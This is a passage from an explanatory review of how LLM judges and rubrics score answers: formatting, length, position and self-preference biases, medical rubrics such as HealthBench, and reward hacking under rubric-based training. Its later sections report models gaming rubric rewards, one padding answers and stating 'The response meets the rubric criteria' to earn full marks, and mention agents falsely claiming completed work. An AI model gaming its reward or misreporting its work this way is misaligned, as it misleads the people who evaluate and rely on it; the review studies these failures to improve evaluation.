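where X describes features such as length and formatting. A small set of human labels is enough to estimate β and γ, and the correction then removes only the part of the judge's preference that people don't share. If β is 1, people give lists a bonus of 0.3 and the judge gives them 0.8, it subtracts 0.5 and leaves 0.3. Polo and colleagues warn that removing a feature valued by both could move the judge further from people. Across six LLM judges, their method improved agreement with human ratings.

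That result is good for predicting human votes but less helpful for addressing legibility bias, because hurried voters may also give lists too much credit. In *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) argue more broadly that human judgments are often a poor standard, because studies define their criteria vaguely or not at all. The method could still help if the labels came from people who had checked the answers, since the 0.3 would then be close to the credit lists deserve.

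### Changing the judge's prompt and procedure

A regression corrects a whole ranking after the votes are in, and changing what an LLM judge does can correct each verdict. In *Judging the Judges*, Sadman Kabir Soumik compared nine strategies, counting a basic prompt as one of them, on five judges and three sets of pairs. To measure bias, he built pairs with the same content, for which a tie was the correct verdict, and calculated

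bias = share of verdicts for the version with the feature − share against it

A score of 1 means that the judge always chose that version, and 0 means no overall preference. With the basic prompt, the scores were:

| Judge | Formatted over plain | Longer over shorter |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.44 |
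| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 |

No judge's preference for the first of two identical answers exceeded 0.04. Identical answers are an easy test of position bias, since a judge can detect that they match. On real pairs of answers, asking in both orders and recording a tie whenever the verdict changed raised the share of ties from 3–4% to 13–21% for four of the five judges. Order still seems to matter in many closer cases, although some of the changed verdicts are probably noise.

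The judges differ in how much they favor length, so a fixed penalty on long answers would help with some and overcorrect others. Claude's score of −0.12 is a net difference of only six pairs out of 50, too few to show that it prefers brevity. The pairs were also imperfect, because the model asked to expand the answers returned a shorter version in 16 of the 50. In a separate test, Soumik cut good answers to about 40% of their length, and each of the five judges chose the complete version at least 88% of the time, which shows that they did not simply dislike or ignore length.

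Formatting mattered most where it could plausibly help the reader. Claude and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the formatted version every time on mathematics questions, but their scores on creative writing were only 0.00 and +0.25. GPT-4o preferred plain prose for creative writing (−0.45). Each of these scores is based on 20 verdicts. Soumik argues that the overall preference is a bias because two human annotators barely shared it. But Soumik was one of the annotators, and the two agreed on only 53% of the 30 pairs they judged.

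The main results compare the basic prompt with four alternatives. One asks in both orders. Another has the judge score accuracy, relevance, completeness, clarity and depth of reasoning before giving a separate overall verdict. A third asks for step-by-step reasoning first. The combined strategy asks for both the scores and the reasoning, in both orders. Agreement with human verdicts on 400 pairs from MT-Bench was:

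| Judge | Basic prompt | Both orders | Criterion scores | Reasoning first | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 66.7% | 66.0% | 66.2% | 65.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0% | 58.8% | 60.0% | 65.2% | 69.5% |
| GPT-4o | 65.0% | 66.5% | 64.0% | 65.4% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0% | 68.0% | 67.2% | 66.0% | 69.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5% | 68.2% | 65.5% | 65.5% | 71.0% |

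About one of the 20 comparisons against the basic prompt would be expected to look significant by chance, so Soumik applied the Holm–Bonferroni correction. It requires the smallest p-value to be below 0.05/20, the next below 0.05/19, the third below 0.05/18 (0.0028), and so on until one fails. The gains from the combined strategy passed for Claude and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Claude's gain from reasoning first had the third-smallest p-value. It passed in a regression on all the verdicts (p = 0.0009) but not in a simpler test that counts the pairs on which only one prompt was right (p = 0.004). Llama's gain from the combined strategy and Flash's from asking in both orders did not pass.

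A judge could agree more closely with people and still become more biased. The combined strategy gave Claude the largest gain on MT-Bench, but Claude's preference for formatting rose slightly, from 0.68 to 0.73. Its length preference went from −0.12 to +0.14, and GPT-4o's from −0.04 to +0.28. Reasoning first was more effective at reducing the preference for formatting, lowering Claude's score to 0.49 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's to 0.60, but it raised GPT-4o's preference for longer answers to +0.26. No strategy reduced the preference for length in all the judges.

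Some of the improvement probably came from changes in how often the judges called ties. The human verdicts included 97 ties, and a judge got credit for one only if it also called a tie. With the basic prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash called 17 ties, so it was bound to miss at least 80 of the 97. With the combined strategy, it called 65. Claude went from 98 ties to 50, so its gain seems to have come from picking a winner more often.

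The strategies performed differently on 200 of LLMBar's misleading pairs, where one response is clearly better:

| Judge | Basic prompt | Both orders | Reasoning first | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.5% | 76.0% | 83.5% | 76.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74.0% | 70.0% | 87.0% | 78.0% |
| GPT-4o | 73.4% | 62.3% | 76.4% | 65.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.5% | 60.0% | 70.5% | 53.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 80.0% | 78.5% | 83.0% | 81.0% |

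Asking in both orders lowered accuracy for every judge, largely because the procedure records a tie when a judge is right in one order and wrong in the other, and a tie is always wrong on these pairs. A developer could avoid most of this loss by averaging the two verdicts. Claude gained 13 points by reasoning first, which is the clearest sign in the study that a prompt can help a judge recognise the better response. Jeong and colleagues had found that asking for an explanation slightly lowered accuracy on LLMBar, so the benefit may depend on the judge and the wording.

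Soumik recommends stripping the formatting from both answers before judging, or telling the judge to disregard it, but neither is one of the nine strategies. Stripping the formatting would certainly remove the influence of headings, but it would also remove any real help they give. An instruction is less certain to work. Chehbouni and colleagues cite research in which LLM judges often applied their own definition of a criterion instead of the one in the prompt, and confused one quality with another.

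### Helping the judge to check

Style control and plain text reduce the credit that responses get for visible virtues, but they don't reveal hidden ones. Retraining a reward model on examples in which jargon loses doesn't reveal them either. Having the judge reason before choosing can reveal some hidden faults, as can PREPAIR, which has the judge assess each response alone first. Both methods work only for faults that the judge knows enough to recognise. A judge that doesn't know the daily limit for ibuprofen needs a reference answer or a search to catch a response that gets it wrong.

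The signal-extraction example shows why the distinction matters. Here "control" means subtracting visible quality from the quick judge's verdict, and "checking" means cutting the error variance from 3 to 1/3, as before. If visible and hidden quality vary equally from pair to pair and are unrelated, the judge picks the better answer this often:

| What visible quality is really worth | Quick judgment | With control | With checking | With both |
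|---|---|---|---|---|
| As much as hidden quality | 79% | 62% | 88% | 71% |
| Nothing | 57% | 67% | 69% | 83% |

Controlling for visible features helps when they are mere decoration but does harm when they are valuable. Checking helps in both cases, so it is the safer choice for a developer who isn't sure how much value headings add. If headings are only decoration, doing both is best.

A judge may not use better information well. In the EMBER experiments, GPT-4o was given the reference answer and still rejected many correct answers because they contained a hedge. Soumik also ran a strategy that supplies a reference answer but left it out of the main comparison.

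When an assistant works as an agent, a judge can check the record of what it did. In June 2026 Arena launched a leaderboard for such agents that uses signals from real sessions rather than votes alone. One signal tracks command-line errors. It was first based on simple rules, which flagged correct tests and empty searches as failures and missed errors hidden inside longer commands. In October Arena replaced the rules with an LLM judge that examines each command's purpose and outcome and the cause of any error. A separate index, introduced the same month, covers failures such as deceptive completion, where an agent says the work is done and the record can show that it isn't.

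Arena also had to change what it counted, because its earlier scores rewarded visible recoveries and overlooked the absence of mistakes. The old command-line score measured how quickly a model recovered from an error, so a model that made no errors got no credit. The score for following corrections had a similar flaw, because a model that made more mistakes had more chances to fix one. Arena now counts failures per command and evaluates every turn it can judge, so getting things right the first time improves the score. The sessions had always contained the information needed for this.

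## Judging with a rubric instead of an overall preference

Arena changed what it counted when scoring agents. A developer can do the same for single answers with a rubric, a list of weighted criteria that the judge checks separately instead of giving one overall verdict. If the ibuprofen dose is on the list, the judge has to consider it, but whoever writes the list has to think of including it.

### How rubric scoring works

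In a survey titled *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) distinguish rubrics that grade several qualities on a scale from rubrics that reduce each criterion to a yes-or-no question. HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical advice, uses yes-or-no criteria. Scoring an answer takes three steps:

1. An author writes criteria for the particular question and gives each a number of points, positive for good content and negative for errors and risks. Physicians wrote HealthBench's criteria. Other developers use language models, or have experts revise a model's draft.
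2. A judge, usually an LLM, reads the answer with one criterion and decides whether the answer meets it. In *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026), for example, the judge must reply with a single word, PRESENT or NOT_PRESENT.
3. A program combines the verdicts. Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026) give HealthBench's formula in *JHealthBench-L*:

score = points for the criteria met / total of the positive points

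An answer that meets a negative criterion loses points.

Adding up a rubric's points lets strengths make up for weaknesses. *ExecRubrics* (2026) points out that adding them assumes the criteria contribute independently. A dangerous dose therefore lowers the score by the same number of points whatever else the answer contains, and enough minor merits can outweigh it.

### Six criteria for the back-pain answers

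Here is an invented rubric for the two back-pain answers, in which most of the criteria only require the answer to mention something:

| Criterion | Points | Formatted answer | Plain answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the advice in three points | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Mentions a daily limit for ibuprofen | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Mentions seeing a doctor | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Mentions an X-ray or other scan | 4 | 4 | 0 |
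| Mentions that people differ | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Mentions gentle movement | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Total | 20 | 17 (85%) | 14 (70%) |

The formatted answer wins. Suppose the author then rewrites two criteria. "Mentions a daily limit for ibuprofen" becomes "Gives the correct over-the-counter limit, 1,200 mg", and "Mentions an X-ray or other scan" becomes "Is correct about scans, which this user does not need". The plain answer meets the second criterion because it doesn't suggest a scan.

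| Criteria about correctness | Formatted answer | Plain answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 70% |
| Dose only | 60% | 70% |
| Scan only | 65% | 90% |
| Both | 40% | 90% |

Either change is enough to reverse the result, even though the answers and the weights stay the same and the judge applies every criterion correctly.

The criterion about doctors still has the original weakness. It gives the formatted answer's generic caveat as much credit as the plain answer's advice to see a doctor if the pain has not eased in a few weeks.

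### Why separate criteria should help

A judge making an overall comparison can choose the tidier answer without considering the dose. If a rubric has a criterion for the dose, the judge must assess it. If the rubric's author has also looked up the correct figure and included it in the criterion, the judge can do this without medical knowledge. In the signal-extraction example, this would remove most of the error from the judge's impression of the dose, and so most of the reason to discount that impression.

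In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, Lin (2026) tested how much a rubric affects the reliability of grading. Versions of two models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, graded answers to questions from Taiwanese national exams. For 12 questions, Lin first removed the detailed criteria but kept any official answer, then removed the official answer too. Reliability, the share of variation in scores that reflects differences between answers, was 0.880 with the full rubric, 0.888 with only the official answer and 0.628 with neither.

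Splitting the judgment into criteria therefore added almost nothing on these questions, while supplying the official answer made a large difference. Without it, the judges could still tell good answers from bad ones on mathematics questions, presumably because they could work out the solution themselves. They did much worse on questions they could check only against the official answer. A list of criteria may be more useful for the many assistant requests that have no official answer.

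Scoring each answer alone also means the plain back-pain answer can't lose points for looking thin beside a longer one. In Lin's main experiment, Sonnet's answers were 2.3 times as long as Luna's but earned almost the same average score (0.875 against 0.868). This suggests the judges did not reward length for its own sake, although the experiment did not vary length while keeping content fixed, and no human checked the scores.

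Judging each criterion separately may also limit the halo effect, in which a good overall impression raises the scores for every quality. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) gives this as a reason to have the judge consider one criterion at a time. *RubricEval* (2026), which tested LLM judges on 3,486 verdicts about whether responses followed instructions, found that judging criteria separately was more accurate than judging a whole checklist at once. Even so, GPT-4o was right on only 56% of the hard cases.

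The verdicts also leave a record. If a developer thinks the formatted answer scored too high, they can see that it got four points for mentioning an X-ray and change that criterion. With only an overall preference, they would have no specific criterion to correct.

### How the author can introduce the bias

A rubric criterion such as "mentions a daily limit" is easy to write, but specifying "1,200 mg" takes research, and penalising a needless X-ray requires anticipating that an answer might suggest one. A rubric author in a hurry may therefore favour visible content for much the same reasons as a judge in a hurry. Even a judge who applies the rubric without error will then reproduce the bias.

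Existing rubrics distribute points in a way that is consistent with this. In the collections analysed by *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), 90.2% of the weight was on criteria for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a format, and only 8.6% was on criteria for avoiding something. But the 90.2% includes criteria that require a specific assertion, which may test accuracy strictly. The labelling instructions in *Eat Your Precision* (2026) likewise count "correctly states that X" as a criterion for including something. The share of points a wrong answer could earn is therefore probably smaller than 90%, but leaving something out for good reason seems to earn very little.

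*Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026) shows how much a judge's verdicts can depend on who writes the rubric. A judge passed 95.8% of a set of correct reports when using six hand-written checks, but only 4.2% when using twelve checks generated by a model. The judge caught every flawed report with either list, and changing the judge or the layout of the checks made little difference. With the generated checks, correct reports failed mostly for omitting content they were not supposed to contain. An assistant scored by such a list would score higher by covering more topics, whether or not anyone needed them.

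Physicians' criteria can also penalise good advice when they are applied in a setting they weren't written for. Hisada and colleagues adapted 79 HealthBench conversations for Japan and compared the results with those from a plain translation. In one conversation, a user has chest pain, and Claude Opus 5.5 correctly advises calling 119, the Japanese emergency number. The answer scored 51% under the translated rubric, which required Brazilian numbers, and 84% under the adapted one. None of 54 answers from 18 models met the translated criterion for the emergency call, while 48 met the adapted one. The other six told the user to call an ambulance or go to an emergency department but left out the number.

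GPT-5.5 drafted the adapted criteria, and physicians revised them. The model tended to add conditions, while it was mostly the physicians who removed inappropriate criteria and changed the weights. The original rubrics also had faults. One awarded seven points for advice to stop a medicine and also deducted ten points for the same advice.

Good criteria do not guarantee unbiased verdicts either. The workers in Hosking and colleagues' experiment were marking specific errors, yet they overlooked many in assertive texts.

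### Agreement with physicians

To test an LLM judge on a medical rubric, researchers compare its verdicts with physicians'. Simple accuracy can mislead when most answers fail most criteria. If answers meet only 20 of 100 criteria, a judge that always says "not met" is 80% accurate. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) therefore uses macro-F1, which calculates a score for each verdict and averages the two:

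F1 = 2 × true positives / (2 × true positives + false positives + false negatives)

The judge that always says "not met" gets 0 for "met" and 0.89 for "not met", an average of only 0.44.

Hisada and colleagues compared nine versions of LLM judges with physicians on 997 criteria. The judges scored between 0.795 and 0.851 on a balanced F1 measure, while pairs of physicians scored 0.756 against each other. The two comparisons use different standards, so they don't show that the models are better judges than physicians. The models were scored against verdicts that physicians had reviewed together to settle disagreements, while the physicians were scored against each other's individual verdicts from before that review. A fairer test would compare each physician with a standard based on the other physicians' verdicts, as the clinical reasoning benchmark does.

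Agreement on the listed criteria also can't show whether the list covers what matters. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) had a model insert one error, such as a wrong dose or a missed warning, into a copy of each answer to a set of medical questions. A judge then scored the original and altered answers with the same rubric. Twelve reviewers with clinical training examined a sample of the errors, and in 80% of their reviews they judged that the error would change the diagnosis or treatment.

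The measure of success was

AUROC = share of pairs in which the original scored higher + half the share of ties

where 0.5 means that the rubric did not distinguish the answers at all. The result was 0.599 on HealthBench and close to 0.5 on HealthBench Professional, a related test with only about two criteria per question instead of 11. The most common outcome on both was a tie. In one illustration, a dose a hundred times too high left the answer with a score indistinguishable from the original's.

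The reviewers agreed that wrong doses could change treatment, yet these were among the errors the rubrics detected least well. A rubric's author can often foresee that an answer might fail to recommend urgent care, but can't list every possible wrong dose or needless addition. A criterion that gives the correct dose limit for a drug can catch any wrong limit, but the author has to expect the answer to mention that drug. The back-pain question is an easy case because it explicitly asks for the limit.

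Criteria that checked specific facts did make rubrics more sensitive in another of Farrow and colleagues' tests, which used 490 pairs of correct and incorrect medical answers. Removing these criteria from the most detailed rubrics lowered AUROC on the hardest pairs from 0.792 to 0.662 and raised ties from 3.6% to 39%.

A strict rubric can prevent a knowledgeable judge from using what it knows. The instructions in *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) tell the judge not to reward headings or confident wording by themselves, but also not to add criteria. A judge that recognised 3,200 mg as dangerous could not record that if the rubric's only relevant criterion were "mentions a daily limit".

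A separate fact check can help. For 380 HealthBench pairs that had tied, Farrow and colleagues had a system split each answer into claims and search for evidence. The system isolated the inserted error as a claim in 88.7% of cases and flagged 87.5% of those, or about 78% overall. But it also flagged at least one claim in 55.3% of the original answers. Some of those flags may have been correct, since nobody had verified the originals.

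### The order of the list

Position bias persists when a judge grades one answer at a time, because the judge still reads the rubric's scores as a list. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) had six open models grade texts on a five-point scale, with a description of each score. They rotated the descriptions so that every score appeared equally often in every position. A judge that ignored position would then choose each position 20% of the time. On a set of news summaries, Gemma 3 27B chose the last position 31.4% of the time and the first only 11.5%. GPT-OSS-20B was biased towards the first position.

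When the prompt listed several criteria, their order also shifted a criterion's average score by up to 0.8 points. Judging each criterion in a separate run would avoid this second effect but not the first.

Xu and colleagues ranked four responses per prompt twice, once with the score descriptions in one fixed order and once with scores averaged over all rotations of that order. Average agreement with people often changed little, but the top response differed for 15–41% of prompts, depending on the judge and dataset. Some of these changes probably came from breaking ties, since scores from one fixed order are mostly whole numbers.

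Telling the judges to ignore the order made almost no difference. Averaging over several orders was more effective, and using three orders improved agreement with people about 70% as much as using ten. Like position bias between two responses, the effect of order does not specifically favour headings or hedges.

### Judges who favour their own answers

Self-preference could be more closely related to legibility bias, because a judge may recognise its own style. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) tested it in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*. Twelve models wrote answers and then judged one another's and their own. Some criteria were entirely objective, such as "no commas" or passing a test of computer code, so a program could identify every failure. The researchers then calculated

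self-preference ratio = share of its own failures that a judge passes / average share of unrelated models' failures that it passes

A generally lenient judge can still have a ratio of 1, because it is equally lenient to everyone. For four of the judges, the ratios and their 95% ranges were:

| Judge | Instruction rules | Code tests | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.47 (0.48–2.53) | 20.15 (16.57–24.58) | 1.54 (1.44–1.64) |
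| Qwen 3 235B | 1.30 (1.11–1.48) | 0.83 (0.62–1.07) | 1.12 (1.07–1.18) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 (0.64–1.32) | 1.78 (1.58–1.99) | 0.93 (0.86–1.01) |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.12 (0.98–1.27) | 1.34 (1.30–1.38) | 0.71 (0.69–0.73) |

GPT-5's verdicts on the code tests were 97% accurate, so its ratio of 20 is less alarming than it looks. A judge that wrongly passed 4% of its own failures and 0.2% of other models' would have the same ratio. GPT-5's failures might have been harder to spot, since it writes better code. But when Pombal and colleagues compared code that was similarly hard to judge, GPT-5's ratio was still between 7 and 15 in three of the four groups.

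On the instruction rules, only two of the twelve judges had a ratio clearly above 1. On HealthBench, where the standard was the majority verdict of five LLM judges, six judges favoured their own answers and four judged them more harshly. The effect on scores can still be large. GPT-5 gave itself about 4 points out of 100 more than its treatment of other models would predict, and the small Gemma 3 4B gave itself nearly 11 more.

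Pombal and colleagues also compared judging methods on the instruction rules, using only open models. Self-preference was significantly stronger in pairwise comparison than with a rubric, but a rubric did not clearly reduce it compared with a single overall score. Most of the benefit may therefore come from judging each answer separately. Taking the majority verdict of five different models reduced self-preference further but did not eliminate it.

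Negative criteria made self-preference worse on HealthBench, as did criteria about communication and emergency referrals. This is a problem for anyone trying to give more weight to what a response rightly leaves out, because "does not suggest a needless X-ray" is most naturally a negative criterion.

### Criteria drawn from the two answers

A rubric written in advance can miss the very difference that matters. In *Open Rubric System*, Jia, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe OpenRS, which puts the two responses back side by side:

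1. An LLM lists the important differences between the responses.
2. It writes weighted criteria for those differences, following a general guideline that the researchers call a meta-rubric.
3. For each criterion, it gives a verdict from −2 (the first response is much worse) to +2 (much better).
4. A program calculates the weighted average of the verdicts:

s = (w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₖvₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

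Program-checked rules, such as word limits, can supplement the comparison.

For the back-pain answers, the list of differences should include the conflicting doses and the X-ray, even if nobody had anticipated either. What happens next depends on the judge's knowledge. In this invented calculation, positive verdicts favour the formatted answer:

| Criterion | Weight | Judge who knows the medicine | Judge who does not |
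|---|---|---|---|
| Correct dose | 5 | −2 | 0 |
| Appropriate tests | 3 | −1 | +1 |
| Easy to follow | 2 | +1 | +1 |
| Weighted average | | −1.1 | +0.5 |

The second judge can't tell which dose is right and mistakes the X-ray for a sign of thoroughness, so the formatted answer wins. Criteria drawn from the pair show a judge what to check, but unlike the revised rubric, they don't include the correct dose.

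Jia and colleagues tested OpenRS on pairs with a known or preferred better response. The figures are percentages of correct choices:

| Version | RewardBench 2 | Human preferences (Chinese) | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full OpenRS | 90.7 | 82.3 | 93.0 |
| Without listing the differences first | 88.9 | 80.6 | 91.8 |
| Criteria written without seeing the responses | 86.2 | 75.5 | – |
| Each response scored alone | 86.1 | 76.2 | 91.1 |
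| Guideline before refinement | 85.4 | 74.6 | – |

RM-Bench is the most relevant of these tests to legibility bias, because its better response may be shorter or less formatted. Comparing the responses instead of scoring each alone gained 1.9 points there, versus 4.6 on RewardBench 2 and 6.1 on the human preferences. Part of the larger gains could come from matching voters' tastes, including a preference for style. These tests don't include a plain overall comparison by the same judge, so they don't measure how much the criteria contribute.

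Other developers derive criteria from preference data by asking a model what distinguishes the responses people chose. Jia and colleagues warn that these criteria can reflect the preferences of particular annotators or models. If hurried raters chose confident answers, the model may list "sounds authoritative" as though it were a standard of quality.

OpenRS uses preference labels to improve its general guideline, though not to write the criteria for each pair. A model repeatedly edits the guideline, and the system keeps the versions that best match about 2,000 human-labelled preferences. The same problem could therefore arise indirectly. If those labels favour lists, as the Skywork annotators' choices did, a rule that rewards lists would match them better than chance, so the system could keep it. Labels from people who had checked the answers would reduce this risk. Because the guideline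 is ordinary text, a developer can at least find such a rule and delete it, which is much harder to do with a preference learned by a reward model.

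## What happens when models are trained on rubric scores

A rubric that ranks finished answers sensibly can still be a poor training reward. Training a model on rubric scores shifts its answers towards whatever raises the score, including errors the judge overlooks and content no user wanted. In recent experiments, small open models earned higher rubric scores as training went on, while their answers got worse by other measures. This was partly because judges gave credit for things the answers did not contain. Flaws in the rubrics also contributed, but researchers disagree about whether the rubrics left out important criteria or combined the criteria badly.

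Most of these experiments train the model with GRPO. For each prompt, the model writes a group of 8 or 16 answers, and a judge scores each one against the rubric. Training then makes answers that score above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. Five passes through 12,500 prompts, with 16 answers per prompt each time, require a million judgments, so developers often choose a cheap judge.

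### Credit for content that is not there

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Anas Mahmoud and colleagues at Scale AI measured how much the choice of judge matters. They trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science prompts, using rubrics that language models had generated. The judge was either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) rechecked the verdicts but took no part in training. Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria for which the model had newly earned credit and calculated

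share wrongly credited = weight of new credits that all three panel models reject / weight of all new credits

| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Stayed at 15–21% | Stayed at 19–28% |

By the end of the medical run with GPT-4o-mini, all three panel models rejected about two-thirds of new credits. The share rejected rose similarly for models with 14 and 32 billion parameters. On HealthBench, which was not used in training, the model trained with GPT-4o-mini improved from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277. The model trained with GPT-OSS-120B reached 0.319 and stayed close to that score.

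GPT-4o-mini looks much better on ordinary answers. When Mahmoud and colleagues compared both judges with medical experts on answers from GPT-4 models, macro-F1 was 76.3 for GPT-4o-mini and 80.2 for GPT-OSS-120B. A judge can apparently do respectably on a normal accuracy test and still be a bad judge for training, because training pushes the model toward answers the judge gets wrong.

The researchers had GPT models sort 53,447 wrongly credited criteria by the kind of error. The examples here are invented:

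| What the judge did | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted part of a criterion as the whole | 36.0% | The criterion requires the daily limit and a warning not to exceed it, and the answer gives only the limit |
| Treated something unstated as stated | 34.6% | The criterion requires the daily limit, and the answer only says to follow the packet |
| Accepted something related but different | 29.4% | The criterion requires advice to see a doctor if the pain lasts for weeks, and the answer says a doctor should confirm the advice |

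GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but in nearly the same proportions.

*MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) tested whether judges give credit for missing content. GPT-5.5 edited 1,000 answers that had earned credit for a criterion, deleting whatever the criterion required. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0% of cases and the newer GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8%. When GPT-5.5 deleted only generic statements and kept the required content, the two judges gave credit in 93.1% and 95.0% of cases. Their rates were therefore only 11 and 25 percentage points lower when the required content was deleted than when generic statements were. Some of the remaining credit may have been fair if the edits left traces of the required content.

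A model can also learn to say that it has met the rubric. In *OPD Before RL*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) first trained a model to imitate answers by a teacher model that could see the rubric, then trained it on rubric scores. By step 600, 75.2% of its answers to science questions referred to the rubric or described their own correctness, structure or length. When asked to derive a physics formula, it described the steps it had supposedly taken, said the answer was at least 7,000 words long and added, "The response meets the rubric criteria." The judge, Qwen3-32B, gave the answer full marks.

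When the researchers had the same judge regrade those answers without accepting such claims as evidence, the model's average score fell from 0.830 to 0.404. They did not regrade the model's other answers, so part of the fall could have come from the new instructions making the judge stricter in general. But a fall this large suggests that the judge had been giving a good deal of credit for stated compliance. A different first stage, in which the teacher gave feedback on the model's own answers, largely avoided the problem, and only 1.7% of that model's answers contained such language.

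### When the judge applies the rubric correctly

A better judge reduces these errors, but Mahmoud and colleagues found that it did not make the trained model's answers better overall. They compared the medical model trained with GPT-OSS-120B with the untrained model on 500 prompts. When the three panel models judged by the rubric, they preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. When they judged without it, they preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. Their average ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7, were:

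| Quality | Untrained | Trained | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

The fall in factual correctness doesn't necessarily mean that each claim became less reliable. The instructions based this rating on the number of errors, with a 5 for one or two and a 3 for three or four. An answer with one error in 10 claims would therefore get a 5, and an answer with three errors in 30 would get a 3, though both are 90% accurate. The trained model's answers were nearly three times as long. In a separate analysis, answers that met more of the criteria calling for something to be included tended to contain more incorrect claims (a correlation of 0.20), but not a higher proportion of incorrect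 claims (−0.01). More errors can still do more harm if the user acts on all of them.

Training raised the share of these presence-based criteria that the model met from 27.6% to 42.5%. The share it met of the criteria about avoiding errors or unwanted content, which carry far less weight, fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Safety disclaimers increased the most, from 25.6% to 60.4%, but the safety rating did not improve.

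This evidence is correlational, since Mahmoud and colleagues did not train a model on rubrics with a different balance. They found a smaller decline on HealthBench questions, where the overall rating fell by 0.24. They consider this consistent with HealthBench giving more weight to avoiding errors. But they tested the same model, trained on the same rubrics, and did not use HealthBench's criteria for the ratings. The questions may instead have suited the trained model better.

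### Why a weighted sum favours easy criteria

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found a similar reversal and attributes it to the way rubrics add up points. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics and tested it on two sets of HealthBench criteria. The coverage score uses detailed criteria specific to each question. The appropriateness score uses criteria that physicians agreed on, which test whether the answer gets the main decision right for the user. Training raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 but lowered appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. The same LLM judge scored both, so a difference between judges can't explain the gap.

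In one test, the user wrote only "My baby has a fever." The trained model replied with 10,890 characters and failed both appropriateness criteria, one of which is that advice to seek emergency care should not be so wordy that it distracts the user from getting help.

The researchers also tested the reward itself by editing the untrained model's answers to 300 medical questions. Naming a specific item from the rubric without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points out of 100. Recommending an unnecessary, risky test raised it by only 0.3 points. Deleting the most important advice lowered it by 0.9 points, about as much as it changed when they paraphrased an answer without altering its meaning.

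The formula for a weighted sum helps to explain this. If pᵢ is the chance that an answer meets criterion *i*, and wᵢ is the weight of that criterion, then

expected reward = (w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₘpₘ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₘ)

Each percentage point added to pᵢ increases the reward by the same amount, no matter how hard it is to achieve or what else is wrong with the answer. Training therefore gains most from criteria that are easy to improve, much as a bonus for test scores can draw teachers away from teaching creative thinking.

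Suppose a rubric for the back-pain question has five equally weighted criteria. One is giving the correct daily limit for ibuprofen, which the model does 20% of the time. Another is saying to take ibuprofen with food, which the model does 50% of the time. A little training could raise the first rate to only 25% but the second to 90%. The food reminder would then add 0.4 / 5 = 0.08 to the expected reward, eight times as much as the 0.05 / 5 = 0.01 from the daily limit.

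### Criteria that must hold together

Their proposed remedy, ProRubric, puts related criteria into two to five groups and gives credit for a group only if the answer meets all of its criteria. If the criteria are independent, raising pᵢ now earns

gain per unit of pᵢ = (weight of the group / total weight) × chance of meeting all the other criteria in the group

With the dose and the food reminder in one group, the gains become:

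| Improvement | Weighted sum | Grouped |
|---|---|---|
| Food reminder from 50% to 90% | +0.080 | +0.032 |
| Correct limit from 20% to 25%, reminder at 50% | +0.010 | +0.010 |
| Correct limit from 20% to 25%, reminder at 90% | +0.010 | +0.018 |

The food reminder still adds more to the score than the right dose at first, but its advantage is smaller, and the dose adds more as the reminder improves. If the model never gave the right dose, the reminder would add nothing.

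ProRubric also rewrites each group as a short description that ends with what would make a response fail that group, such as delaying urgent care. For a question about pain after a car accident, it turned 32 criteria into four groups, covering the emergency, the possible causes, the expected tests and the clarity of the answer. ProRubric still adds the points from different groups together, so a response that misses the emergency can make up for it by explaining the tests well.

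In the editing test, naming an item earned 2.2 points under ProRubric instead of 7.3, and an unnecessary test cost 5.8. Deleting the key advice still cost only 2.2. The results after training, averaged over three runs, were:

| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage | Average length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
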